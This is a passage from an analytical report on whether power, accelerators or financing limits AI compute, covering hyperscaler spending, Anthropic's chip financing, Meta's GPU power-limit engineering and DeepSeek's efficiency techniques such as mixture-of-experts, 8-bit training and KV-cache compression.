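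Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the quarter, although it had forecast more than $50 billion. Weak demand is an unlikely reason, because revenue from its Azure cloud business grew by 48% (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Late chips would reduce spending, and so would late buildings if Microsoft postponed chip deliveries until it had space for them. The timing of payments alone could also explain a gap of this size.

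Investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, worried more about money than about the supply of power or accelerators. D'Innocenzio reports that Alphabet spent over $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter and burned through cash, and that its shares fell sharply. Meta's clearest statement of what limited it in 2026 came from its engineers, who in May ranked power above accelerators as a constraint.

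The change since 2025 fits the argument by Chiam and colleagues that the shortage moved from power to chips, but it is far from proof. Executives choose what to stress, and by October 2026 investors were asking whether the spending would pay off. That gave executives good reason to talk about strong customer demand rather than power delays such as unfinished substations.

### An inference from tokens and electricity

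Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, try to identify the constraint by calculating how many tokens AI's electricity could produce. They take the midpoint of estimates for American AI use in 2024, 65 TWh, and divide it by an energy cost of 0.0005 watt-hours per token:

65 TWh ÷ 0.0005 Wh = 130,000 trillion tokens a year

That is about 44,500 tokens a day for each of eight billion people. They estimate that AI systems actually produced about a trillion tokens a day in mid-2024, or 125 per person. Because output was far below what the energy would allow, they conclude that the binding constraint in 2024 was "hardware deployment, not energy".

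The conclusion does not follow, because the 65 TWh is electricity that AI had already used, not spare supply. If every data centre in 2024 had been short of power and had accelerators waiting to be installed, the chips already running would still have used 65 TWh and produced the same number of tokens. The calculation would still have given 44,500 and 125, so it can't show which input was scarcer.

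The gap between the two figures must have another explanation. Part of it is that some electricity goes to training instead of answering users, and Litowitz and colleagues put training's share of AI's electricity at 30–40%. Their range for the energy per token also extends to 0.002 watt-hours, four times the value they use. If each token takes that much energy and about a third of the electricity goes to training, the possible output falls to about 7,000 tokens per person per day, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 350 to about 60.

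Much of the rest may come from work not counted in tokens, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Idle servers also draw power. The token count is very uncertain too. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate for mid-2025 that is 10 to 100 times higher, and demand growth may not explain all of the difference.

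To show that hardware was the constraint, they would have needed evidence of power that data centres could have used but didn't. They come closer by comparing AI's use with the American grid's annual output, of which it was 1.6%, but annual output is a poor guide to how much power data centres can get. Elsewhere, they repeat Jensen Huang's argument that every data centre is limited by power, so customers should prefer Nvidia's chips even if a competitor's were free. They don't explain how this fits with their finding that hardware was the constraint.

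Even if valid, a result for 2024 would be weak evidence about late 2026, because Microsoft's unplugged chips, the wafer shortage and most of the new power plants came after 2024.

### Whether money is the limit

A developer might be able to get both chips and power but not afford them. The powered compute formula would then need a third term, for the number of accelerators the company can finance. The Information's introduction to a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. Hock Tan of Broadcom said much the same in October.

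Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case for whether financing limits computing capacity. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had provided for the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

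The larger part pays for chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the total, because it profits from selling the chips.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest rate |
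|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | yes | 1 percentage point above US government bonds |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | yes | 5.75% |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | no | 8.5% |

The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, fails. Lenders provided this money before construction began, and at one site, Lake Mariner, they charge 7.75% interest.

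The B row is the most useful because its investors have no guarantee and get their money back last. They still lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%. If a developer paid 8.5% instead of 5.75% on the full $44 billion cost of a gigawatt site, it would owe about $1.2 billion more interest in the first year. That would raise the site's annual cost by about 14%, the same increase that tripling the price of electricity would cause. By the distinction used for power, money was available to Anthropic but somewhat expensive.

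Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, which is convincing for Anthropic. The news site Forkast reports an even larger total of $71 billion of private credit in two months. But most of the $34.5 billion depended on Broadcom's guarantee, and guarantees are limited too. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by 2028. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of debt, less whatever the developers had already repaid. Investors might doubt that it could pay if several developers failed at once.

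The largest companies have mostly paid for their data centres from their own earnings, but this is becoming harder. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion over the year to September. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, insisted that Amazon could fund its plans, and the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than the $220 billion planned for 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Amazon has not had to cut that plan, so money does not yet appear to be the limit.

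Capital may well be the main limit for smaller cloud companies such as Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, because they can't cover a gigawatt site from their profits and they pay more to borrow than Amazon does. Money does not seem to limit the big Chinese internet companies, given the size of their orders for graphics cards. A fall in AI share prices could quickly make money scarcer for American developers, because lenders would want higher rates just as companies needed to borrow more. Chips and power would then become easier to get, since fewer companies could afford them.

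## Which engineering pays off when power is fixed

A developer that can't get more electricity can still get more computing from each watt. Ardestani and colleagues describe how Meta tried to do this at its 150 MW site, from the first plans to daily operation. Meta wanted to get the most computing it could from 150 MW, not to lower its electricity bill.

Their main tool is the power limit, the maximum power an operator lets each accelerator draw. A GB200 GPU can draw up to 1,200 W. A lower limit makes each GPU slower but leaves room in the power budget for more GPUs.

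### How Meta chose a power limit

Meta had to plan 6 to 12 months before the GPUs went on general sale, because their number determined how much cooling and network equipment the site needed. Its engineers therefore relied on the manufacturer's data and their own simulations. They looked for the limit that would give the highest throughput, meaning the rate at which the whole cluster trains a model:

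throughput = number of GPUs × performance per GPU

Both terms depend on the power limit, p. If P is the site's power budget, f(p) is the performance of one GPU and g(p) is all the power the site needs per GPU, then:

number of GPUs = the smaller of P ÷ g(p) and the physical cap

If electricity runs out before the site reaches its physical cap, throughput equals P × f(p) ÷ g(p). Since P is fixed, the best power limit p maximizes f(p) ÷ g(p), which is performance per watt. As *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) explains, this is the inverse of energy per unit of work. Halving the energy per token therefore doubles the number of tokens a site can produce with a fixed power supply.

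For Meta's racks, the power needed per GPU is:

g(p) ≈ 0.9 × (p + share of the rack's other equipment + share of the network)

The factor of 0.9 accounts for components rarely reaching their peaks at the same moment. (The formula printed in the paper divides by 0.9, but its rack budget correctly multiplies by roughly that amount.) With a limit of 960 W, the processors, network cards, fans and electrical losses in the rack bring the total to about 1,555 W per GPU. Allowing for staggered peaks reduces this to about 1,370 W. The switches that connect the racks add about 150 W.

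### Why there is one best limit

Meta simulated training large models at different power limits. The GPU counts in the table follow from Ardestani and colleagues' two sets of results, and all values are relative to a 1,200 W limit.

| Power limit | Performance per GPU | GPUs that fit | Cluster throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | about 115% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | about 120% | 106% |

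Lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduces its performance by only 5%, because much of the work in training doesn't depend on the GPU's full power. Large matrix multiplications slow down, but by a smaller percentage than the cut in power. Memory read speed stays the same down to 1,000 W, then drops 15% by 800 W. The limit hardly matters while GPUs wait for data from one another.

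Raising the limit increases throughput only if performance per GPU grows by a larger percentage than total power per GPU. Going from 900 W to 1,000 W increases throughput, because performance rises by 8% and total power by about 5%. Going from 1,000 W to 1,200 W reduces it, because performance rises by only 5% while total power rises by about 15%. Each extra watt adds less performance, while total power rises linearly, so throughput rises to a single peak near 1,000 W and then falls. At very low limits, the equipment around each GPU uses almost as much power as it does at higher limits, while the GPU does far less work.

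How a power limit affects output and energy use depends on the job. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests of Blackwell GPUs with limits from 300 W to 600 W. When a model answered a single request, it produced about 48 tokens per second at every limit from 400 W up, because memory speed limited it and each GPU drew only about 420 W. At 300 W, output fell to less than a third and the energy per token rose 2.5-fold. But when the system handled four requests per second, 300 W used slightly less energy per token than 400 W. An operator who applied the best limit for one job to another could lose most of the output.

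### Fewer fast GPUs or more slow ones

Meta's planning table compares three ways to fill the 150 MW site. The network, storage, cooling racks and other services left about 118 MW for the GB200 racks.

| | H100 at 700 W | GB200 at 1,200 W | GB200 at 960 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that fit | 108,000 | 74,000 | 86,000 |
| Performance per GPU (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Cluster throughput (H100 cluster = 1) | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

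By these figures, the lower limit raises throughput by about 11%. The simulated curve suggests a gain nearer 8% at 960 W, and the rounding of 2.4 and 2.5 could explain the difference. Meta chose 960 W even though the simulated peak was closer to 1,000 W, possibly because four racks would exceed an electrical panel's rating at 1,000 W. At 960 W, they fit with less than 1 kW to spare.

The network is one reason the site ended up with about 83,000 GPUs instead of 86,000. The GPUs connect through three levels of switches, and each switch has a fixed number of ports, which limits how many GPUs the network can connect. Adding a fourth level would have used more power and slowed communication. The site therefore reached the physical cap in the formula just before it reached its power budget.

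Once the cap takes effect, maximising performance per watt no longer gives the best result. If Meta had kept the 83,000 GPUs at 960 W, the power meant for the other 3,000 would have gone unused. That power comes to roughly 45 W for each installed GPU. Meta later raised the limit by a similar amount, but its engineers justified the increase with measurements of the racks' actual power consumption.

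### When the GPUs run out first

Ardestani and colleagues do not work out the case of a developer with plenty of power and too few GPUs, but their planning table allows a rough calculation. Suppose the developer can get only 74,000 GB200s. At a limit of 1,200 W each, they do the work of 185,000 H100s (74,000 × 2.5). At 960 W, they do the work of about 178,000 (74,000 × 2.4), which is 4% less. The simulated curve suggests a loss nearer 8%. The developer has no more GPUs to run on the power saved by the lower limit, so 1,200 W is the better setting.

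The best limit changes gradually between these two cases:

| GPUs the developer can get | Best limit | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| 74,000 or fewer | 1,200 W | power, if fewer than 74,000 |
| 80,000 | roughly 1,080 W | nothing |
| more than 86,000 | about 960–1,000 W | GPUs |

A developer with 80,000 GPUs should install them all and set each GPU's power limit so that together they use all the available power. The limit is a software setting, so it is easy to change later. A company whose GPUs arrive in batches can run the first ones at full speed and lower the limit as it installs more.

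An exception is a site without enough work to keep its GPUs busy. *The Joule Point* (2026) reports that well-chosen limits let GPUs answer the same requests with a quarter to a third less energy. Each answer takes longer, but when demand is light, the operator loses no output, even if it can't buy more GPUs. The energy saved depends heavily on how much delay is acceptable. On Nvidia's older A100, limits that kept 95% of the value of the work saved 13% of the energy when every gain in speed was valuable, and 28% when an answer only had to meet a deadline.

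Lowering the power limit on each GPU saves electricity but requires more GPUs for the same throughput. To match 86,000 GPUs at 960 W, Meta would have needed about 82,600 GPUs at 1,200 W and a site of 167 MW. The lower limit thus saves 17 MW but takes 3,400 more GPUs. If each GPU costs roughly $60,000 including its share of the servers and network, in line with Epoch AI's cost estimates, each megawatt saved costs about $12 million. Building the rest of the data centre costs about $14 million per megawatt. But if the lower limit slows each GPU by 8% instead of 4%, saving a megawatt costs around $40 million. A company that can get another 17 MW quickly may do better to pay for the power and run its GPUs faster.

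Maryam Cope turns the same idea into a general rule in CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, arguing that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the whole system's efficiency in tokens per joule. This is Meta's formula without the physical cap, so it holds only where power is the binding constraint. Cope assumes this is the case everywhere.

### Finding power that nobody uses

Planners always leave a margin, and part of it is unnecessary. Meta had usually allowed 2.5 MW of computing equipment for each main switchboard. At this site it planned for 2.7 MW, 8% more, and left 300 kW of the 3 MW rating for cooling. This was risky because on hot days the cooling equipment sometimes briefly needed more power than the planners had estimated.

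After installation, Meta's engineers checked how much power the racks actually drew. Each rack's power supply reports its own consumption, but these readings were consistently too high. An oscilloscope connected to a rack and the sensors in the panels that feed the racks both showed lower values. The engineers found that the 70th percentile of a rack's readings in each minute came closest to the panel sensors' readings. They then ran a test model, sampled its power use every three seconds and concluded that the GPUs could safely draw 1,020 W instead of 960 W. The extra power improved performance by 2–3%.

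They could not raise the limit further because some switchboards have much less spare capacity than others. On average, the switchboards could supply about 100 W more per GPU. But in a large training job, every GPU has to wait for the slowest one, so GPUs on a switchboard with spare power gain little from running faster than those on the fullest one. This imbalance leaves 5–10% of the site's power unused. Moving storage and other supporting racks away from the fullest switchboards would help a little, and a better layout from the start would help more. The researchers also suggest that software for assigning jobs to GPUs should consider the electrical wiring as well as the network.

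Nvidia advertises much larger savings. In an article about its DSX MaxLPS software, it gives the example of a 100 MW site where only 60 MW reaches useful AI work. Cooling and other building systems take 20 MW, losses in the racks take 10 MW, and failures, restarts and pauses to save progress waste another 10 MW. The software moves unused power between racks, so the operator can reserve 90 kW for a GB200 rack instead of 125 kW and run 39% more racks on the same power. For the newer Rubin racks, Nvidia projects up to 40% more GPUs.

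Most of that gain comes from comparing with a wasteful starting point. Meta already budgets only 98 kW for 72 GB200s (two of its racks), although the equipment could draw 144 kW if every part peaked at once. Cutting that budget to 90 kW would make room for only about 9% more racks. Nvidia also tested inference, which usually draws less power than training, and it profits when customers find room for more GPUs. A site that trains models will probably gain far less than 39%.

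Cooling can save some power too. Rubin racks can use coolant that enters at 45°C, so in many climates outside air can cool it for much of the year without chillers. The power reserved for chillers can then go to GPUs, if the builder has installed wiring and outdoor coolers that allow it. On the hottest days the site may still need that power for cooling, and the GPUs would then have to slow down.

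### Throttling GPUs together

An operator that uses nearly all of its power needs a quick way to cut consumption. When a circuit nears its limit, older systems sharply cut power to some machines or stop their jobs. This is very wasteful in synchronous training because one slow GPU delays thousands of others. If the operator needs to save 100 kW in a job with 10,000 GPUs, taking 10 W from each GPU slows training much less than taking 100 W from a thousand of them.

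Meta's system, Dimmer, starts lowering the limits when a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its capacity. It checks consumption every second but acts on a seven-second average, so it ignores brief spikes. The delay is safe because the circuit breakers are slow to trip. A main switchboard can carry 20% more than its rating for about 45 seconds before its breaker trips. Dimmer slows the GPUs of smaller jobs first to protect the largest training runs. A server that stops receiving Dimmer's signal returns to a limit that is safe for the whole site.

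In one test, the engineers pretended that a panel had 22% less capacity and ran a demanding job on some of its servers for a minute. Dimmer reduced the other servers' average consumption by about 7% and restored their normal limit six minutes after the job ended. The system therefore reacts, but it can keep GPUs slow for much longer than necessary.

Dimmer lets Meta use power that it would otherwise hold back for emergencies, which raised throughput by about 2%. Together, the lower limit at the planning stage, the measured limit and Dimmer raised throughput by about 14% compared with running fewer GPUs at 1,200 W. Roughly two-thirds of that gain came from the decision to buy more GPUs, so a company that considers power only after ordering its hardware misses most of the benefit.

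The same controls could help a site that agrees to use less power when the grid is strained, since operators can slow every GPU a little instead of stopping whole jobs.

### Smoothing power swings

During training, GPUs alternate between calculating at close to full power and exchanging results, when they draw much less. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power drops by 80% almost instantly when it stops calculating. Because all the GPUs switch together, a whole site's consumption can rise and fall by tens of megawatts within a second. Power plants can't follow such changes. Nvidia notes that they need from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

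The frequency of power swings can do more harm than their size. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia found that most of the variation in one large training job's power draw occurred between 0.2 and 3 times per second. Long transmission lines and groups of neighbouring power plants have natural frequencies in the same range, so repeated swings can build up. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. A large training job could cause bigger ones. Newkirk and colleagues add that the swings can also disturb the electricity supply of nearby hospitals and homes.

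A grid operator may therefore refuse to let a site use all its power until the developer has reduced the swings. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do this.

| Method | Effect on training speed | Extra energy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that gives GPUs filler calculations during pauses | slows it by less than 5% | high | a fault in the filler program can crash the training job |
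| GPUs that keep their power above a set minimum | moderate | 10.5% in a simulation with the minimum at 90% | hardware wears out, and some swings remain |
| Energy storage in each rack | very small | low | expensive and takes up space |

Microsoft's filler software, Firefly, monitors each GPU's activity and starts multiplying matrices as soon as it falls. To react in time, it needs new readings every millisecond, and processing them takes up many processor cores. Meta tried a similar trigger, but its power measurements were too slow. Having the training program signal each pause would have required large changes to PyTorch, the software that most developers use to build models. Meta instead runs filler calculations all the time and reduces them when they start to compete with training. The filler can draw up to 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report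 that it completely removed the power swings on a cluster that filled a whole region of Meta's network.

The GB200 also has built-in power smoothing. An operator can set how fast the GPU's power may rise or fall, its minimum power during a job and how long it holds that minimum after the work stops. The hardware reacts faster than software, but the minimum can't exceed 90% of the GPU's rated power, and brief peaks can still reach 110%. Power can therefore still swing by 20% of the rated level, so a 100 MW job couldn't meet a grid operator's requirement to keep swings within 10 MW.

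Engineers also disagree about how long the built-in feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but say that only real use will show how well it holds up. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the feature's life at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle was promoting its own filler software, but it also runs large clusters.

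Filler work takes no power away from other GPUs, because it raises consumption during the pauses, not at the peaks, and the grid connection has to cover the peaks anyway. At a typical American site, where electricity makes up about 7% of annual costs, using 10.5% more energy raises the total by about 0.7%. A 3% slowdown reduces the site's output by 3%, about as much as Meta gained by raising its limit to 1,020 W. However, filling the pauses raises average consumption, and circuit breakers respond to the average over several seconds, so smoothing may use up part of the margin that Meta found in its measurements.

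Storage is the only one of the three methods that could make room for more GPUs. A battery or capacitor in the rack can charge during the pauses and supply power during the calculations, which lowers peak demand on the grid. The design in *EasyRider* builds this smoothing into the rack's power supply and spreads changes that take milliseconds over 30 seconds or more. Storage large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be very expensive for such rare events, so Choukse and colleagues recommend using storage for the constant swings and letting the GPUs handle the rest.

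### More computing per watt from newer chips

The largest gains come from better chips. In Meta's table, replacing H100s with GB200s raises throughput by 70% even at the full 1,200 W, compared with 14% from all the power management. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Nvidia claims up to 50 times more throughput per megawatt than the H100's generation when running the model DeepSeek-R1. That is a best case for inference, where features such as 4-bit arithmetic help a lot. Meta's estimate of about twice the performance per watt is a better guide for training.

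Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the long-term improvement in chips' energy efficiency at 40% a year, which means a doubling every two years. A newer Epoch AI overview, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. In the overview's example, a B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, which works out to 32% a year.

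Google's chips provide a separate check. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that performance per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025. That figure compares 8-bit calculations on the newest chip with 16-bit ones on the oldest. With 16-bit calculations on both chips, the improvement is about 15-fold, or 40% a year.

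Performance per watt rose by only 6% between the TPU v4 of 2021 and the v5p of 2023, then nearly tripled over the next two years, even counting only 16-bit calculations. A company with a fixed power supply would have gained almost nothing by replacing its v4 chips with v5p. Greater efficiency did not reduce Google's need for electricity, since the rated power of its largest TPU system grew 123-fold over the same eight years.

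A chip designed to save power can be the wrong choice for a developer that is short of chips. OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, draws 700 W and only runs trained models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) emphasizes how much work the chip does per unit of power. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that Jalapeño delivers 1.5 to 1.9 times as much throughput per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but that the GB300 delivers 20–25% more throughput per packaged chip. A company with 100 MW and as many chips as it wants should therefore choose Jalapeño, while one that has ample power but can get only 50,000 packaged chips of either type should choose the GB300.

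The choice was still theoretical in 2026, because OpenAI does not expect to make Jalapeño in large numbers until 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* points out that Jalapeño will by then compete with Rubin, against which OpenAI had not tested it. The number of packaged chips is also only a rough measure of scarcity. If memory limits production, a developer needs to know how much work each chip does per gigabyte.

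Engineers who design for a fixed power supply also have to consider the power used outside the chip. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs draw only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so a new GPU that did the same work with half the power would cut the site's consumption by only 20% if nothing else changed. A GPU that did twice the work with the same power would double the site's output. Both have the same performance per watt, but the faster one is much more useful because it raises output without extra processors, network cards or switches.

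### Replacing older chips early

A company that has filled its site and has no prospect of more power can replace working chips with better ones. By Meta's figures, replacing 108,000 H100s with 86,000 GB200s at 960 W would add as much computing as another 98,000 H100s. At $2.40 per H100-hour, the rent that Newkirk and colleagues assume, the extra computing is worth about $2.1 billion a year. The new hardware would cost around $5.2 billion at $60,000 per GPU. If the work closed the site for three months, the company would also lose almost $600 million of computing. The replacement would then pay for itself in a little under three years if rents stayed the same.

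Whether three years is short enough depends on how long the new chips stay useful. Epoch AI gives a median of 3.9 years for frontier training, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5 years, and chips can run finished models for longer. Meta also did the refit without rebuilding the site's cooling system. The GB200 needs liquid cooling, which the building lacks, so Meta placed two cooling racks beside each rack of GPUs to transfer heat from the liquid to the air.

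The old chips sell for little unless they are in short supply. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked second-hand prices on eBay and found that by March 2026 the A100 had lost 84% of its original price and the older V100 more than 99%, with a V100 selling for $60. Yet PC Gamer reported that in the same year one of CoreWeave's founders said even older GPUs were rising in price, and its writer thought buyers were taking whatever they could get. Both accounts may be right, since a small buyer on eBay is in a very different market from a cloud company renting out thousands of GPUs with fast links between them.

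When new chips are scarce, using them to replace working chips is inefficient. A GB200 installed at a new site with its own power adds the work of 2.4 H100s, but it adds the work of only about 1.1 if it replaces H100s that then go into storage. A company therefore gets more computing from its new chips if it fills any powered space it has before removing working ones. It can also avoid the loss by shipping the old H100s to a site with spare electricity.

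An operator can also postpone buying new GPUs by running its existing ones at a moderately lower clock speed. According to *Wattlytics* (2026), this reduces throughput only slightly and provides some of the benefit of new hardware without any capital spending. At a site that is already using all its power, it saves enough to add a few more GPUs of the same type. Meta's factor of 1.9 compares GB200s at 80% of their maximum power with H100s at their full 700 W, so an operator that has already found the best power limit for its H100s would gain less from replacing them.

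## Which engineering pays off when accelerators are fixed

DeepSeek designed the network for training its V3 model to connect up to 16,384 GPUs. It installed only just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. A developer in that position gains no computing power by saving electricity. It has to get more from each accelerator:

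tokens per second = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation ÷ calculations per token

With a fixed number of accelerators, engineers can reduce the calculations that each token needs, use less precise numbers that the chips process faster, or raise utilisation, which is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves on useful work. A chip with too little memory has low utilisation because it can't take on enough work to stay busy.

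### Using a small part of a large model

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Like DeepSeek-R1, it uses only a few of its experts for each token, so it uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. Training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen-72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, which both use all their parameters for every token. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, consider V3's performance comparable to or better than that of both models. By their assessment, V3 at least matches Llama with about a tenth of the training computation per token.

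The drawback is that all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, since any expert may be needed next. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, more than eight H800s can hold. The design saves arithmetic but uses more memory, which may be the scarcer of the two in China. It still works for DeepSeek because many GPUs can share one copy of the experts while serving thousands of users. A company with eight GPUs and a few customers gains much less.

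### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory, and an H800 can process about twice as many per second. But they are much less precise, and rounding errors build up when a GPU adds thousands of them. The H800 adds to the error by cutting off part of each number during the addition.

DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scale, so that one very large value doesn't force all the others to be rounded to zero. The GPU then adds the partial results at higher precision. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, accuracy was less than 0.25% worse than with 16-bit numbers. The method takes some extra time on the H800, which has to move partial results from one part of the chip to another to apply the scales. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can apply the scales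 directly.

The engineers also developed an 8-bit logarithmic number format that was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit numbers. They never used it because converting data to and from the format could add 50–100% overhead to transfers between GPUs.

DeepSeek's next generation of models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, stores its experts with only 4 bits per parameter, according to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Existing chips calculate no faster with this format, so its benefit is to save memory. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as V3. If nearly all of them belong to experts, the model takes up about 800 GB, only a fifth more than V3.

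### Working around slow links

To comply with the export controls, Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between GPUs in an H800 server from 900 to 400 GB per second, but kept the H100's speed in AI arithmetic. DeepSeek therefore avoided training methods that split a single calculation across several GPUs, because these require constant communication.

DeepSeek also changed how V3 selects experts. In the setup Zhao and colleagues describe, each layer's 256 experts sit on eight servers, 32 on each. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the token would cross the network eight times, and the network between servers is about four times slower than even the reduced links inside them. DeepSeek therefore limits each token to experts on at most four servers. The network carries one copy to each server, and the internal links pass it on to the other GPUs there. This halves the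 worst-case network traffic, but it sometimes rules out experts that V3 would otherwise have used. Up to 20 of each GPU's processing units also have to handle communication instead of calculation.

DeepSeek dropped the rule in V4. Its engineers now divide the experts into small groups, so that a GPU can calculate with one group while the data for the next is still arriving. In their tests on Nvidia and Ascend chips, inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with good software that lacked this overlap. They calculate that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion calculations per second. Beyond that point, faster links add almost nothing.

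A GPU that calculates, reads memory and communicates all at once draws a lot of power. The V4 engineers found that GPUs slowed down when they reached their power limits, so the engineers ask chipmakers to leave more headroom. Meta lowered its GPUs' power limits to fit in more GPUs, but a developer with no more GPUs to install would rather raise the limits.

### How attention memory limits the number of users

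When a model writes an answer, it stores data about every earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The GPU has to read this cache for every new token but does little arithmetic with each number, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory.

A model processes earlier text with many "attention heads", each of which captures different relationships. In the simplest design, every head stores its own data. Qwen and Llama save memory by having several heads share the same data. V3 saves more by compressing the data from all the heads in a layer into one short list of numbers. The compression is learned during training and loses little information. V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, compared with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B.

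Suppose a developer spreads a model over many H800s with 80 GB of memory each. Parameters take up half of each GPU's memory, leaving 40 GB for the cache. Each user has a conversation of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, so each user needs 0.7 GB and one GPU has room for 56 users.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache per user | Users per GPU |
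|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 5.2 GB | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 3.3 GB | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 0.7 GB | 56 |

Holding more conversations in memory also lets the GPU produce more tokens. To generate the next token for every user, it has to read the model's parameters and all the stored conversations. Reading a full memory takes about the same time whether it holds 7 conversations or 56, so with 56 the GPU produces about eight times as many tokens in that time. A developer serving 5,600 such users would need 100 GPUs with V3's cache and 800 with Llama's.

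Real gains are often smaller because at some point the GPU runs out of arithmetic or network capacity instead of memory. A service with only ten users at a time also gains nothing from room for 56.

V3 can also guess one token ahead and check the guess in the next step. The guess is right 80–90% of the time, which makes answers appear 1.8 times as fast. Zhao and colleagues concede that this slightly reduces the GPUs' total output, so it helps users who want faster answers more than it helps developers who are short of chips.

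### Sparse attention

Compression makes the stored data smaller, but an ordinary model still compares every new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, used sparse attention to avoid most of these comparisons. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the model reads only the tokens with the highest scores.

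V4 combines this with heavier compression and alternates between two kinds of layer. In the first kind, the model merges every four tokens into one entry, scores the entries and reads the highest-scoring ones. In a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro reads 1,024 of 250,000 entries, or 0.4%. In the second kind, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, roughly 7,800 for the same text. In both kinds, it also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

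At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's calculations per token and 10% of its cache. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2% the size of a common design's, which works out to around 5 KB per token for a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers. The GPU in the example could then hold the caches of about 800 users with 10,000 tokens each, or eight with a million each. V3 would need 70 GB of cache for one million-token conversation.

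The gains are much smaller for short texts, where attention is a minor part of the work. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion, so V4-Pro probably needs about a third more calculations in a brief chat. The smaller V4-Flash is more useful to a developer with few chips. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as V3.2, and its base version beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Both the new design and better training data contributed to that result. V4 still has some trouble with very long texts, and in one test its ability to find information visibly declined beyond 128,000 tokens.

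DeepSeek is still working on the same problem. Its newest report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has the subtitle "Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression".

### Sharing GPUs among many models

A cloud company can waste GPUs even if every model it offers is efficient. Alibaba's marketplace has thousands of models, most of which customers rarely use. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17.7% of a fleet of about 30,000 GPUs was reserved for models that together received 1.35% of requests.

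The obvious remedy is to put several models on each GPU, but an 80 GB GPU can hold only two models with 14 billion parameters each. Another is to load a model when a request arrives and remove it after the answer. This saves less than one would expect because answers take so long. Xiang and colleagues consider 100 models that each get a request every 27 seconds on average and take about 17 seconds to answer it. The expected number of models that are busy at any moment is:

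100 × (1 − e^(−17/27)) ≈ 47

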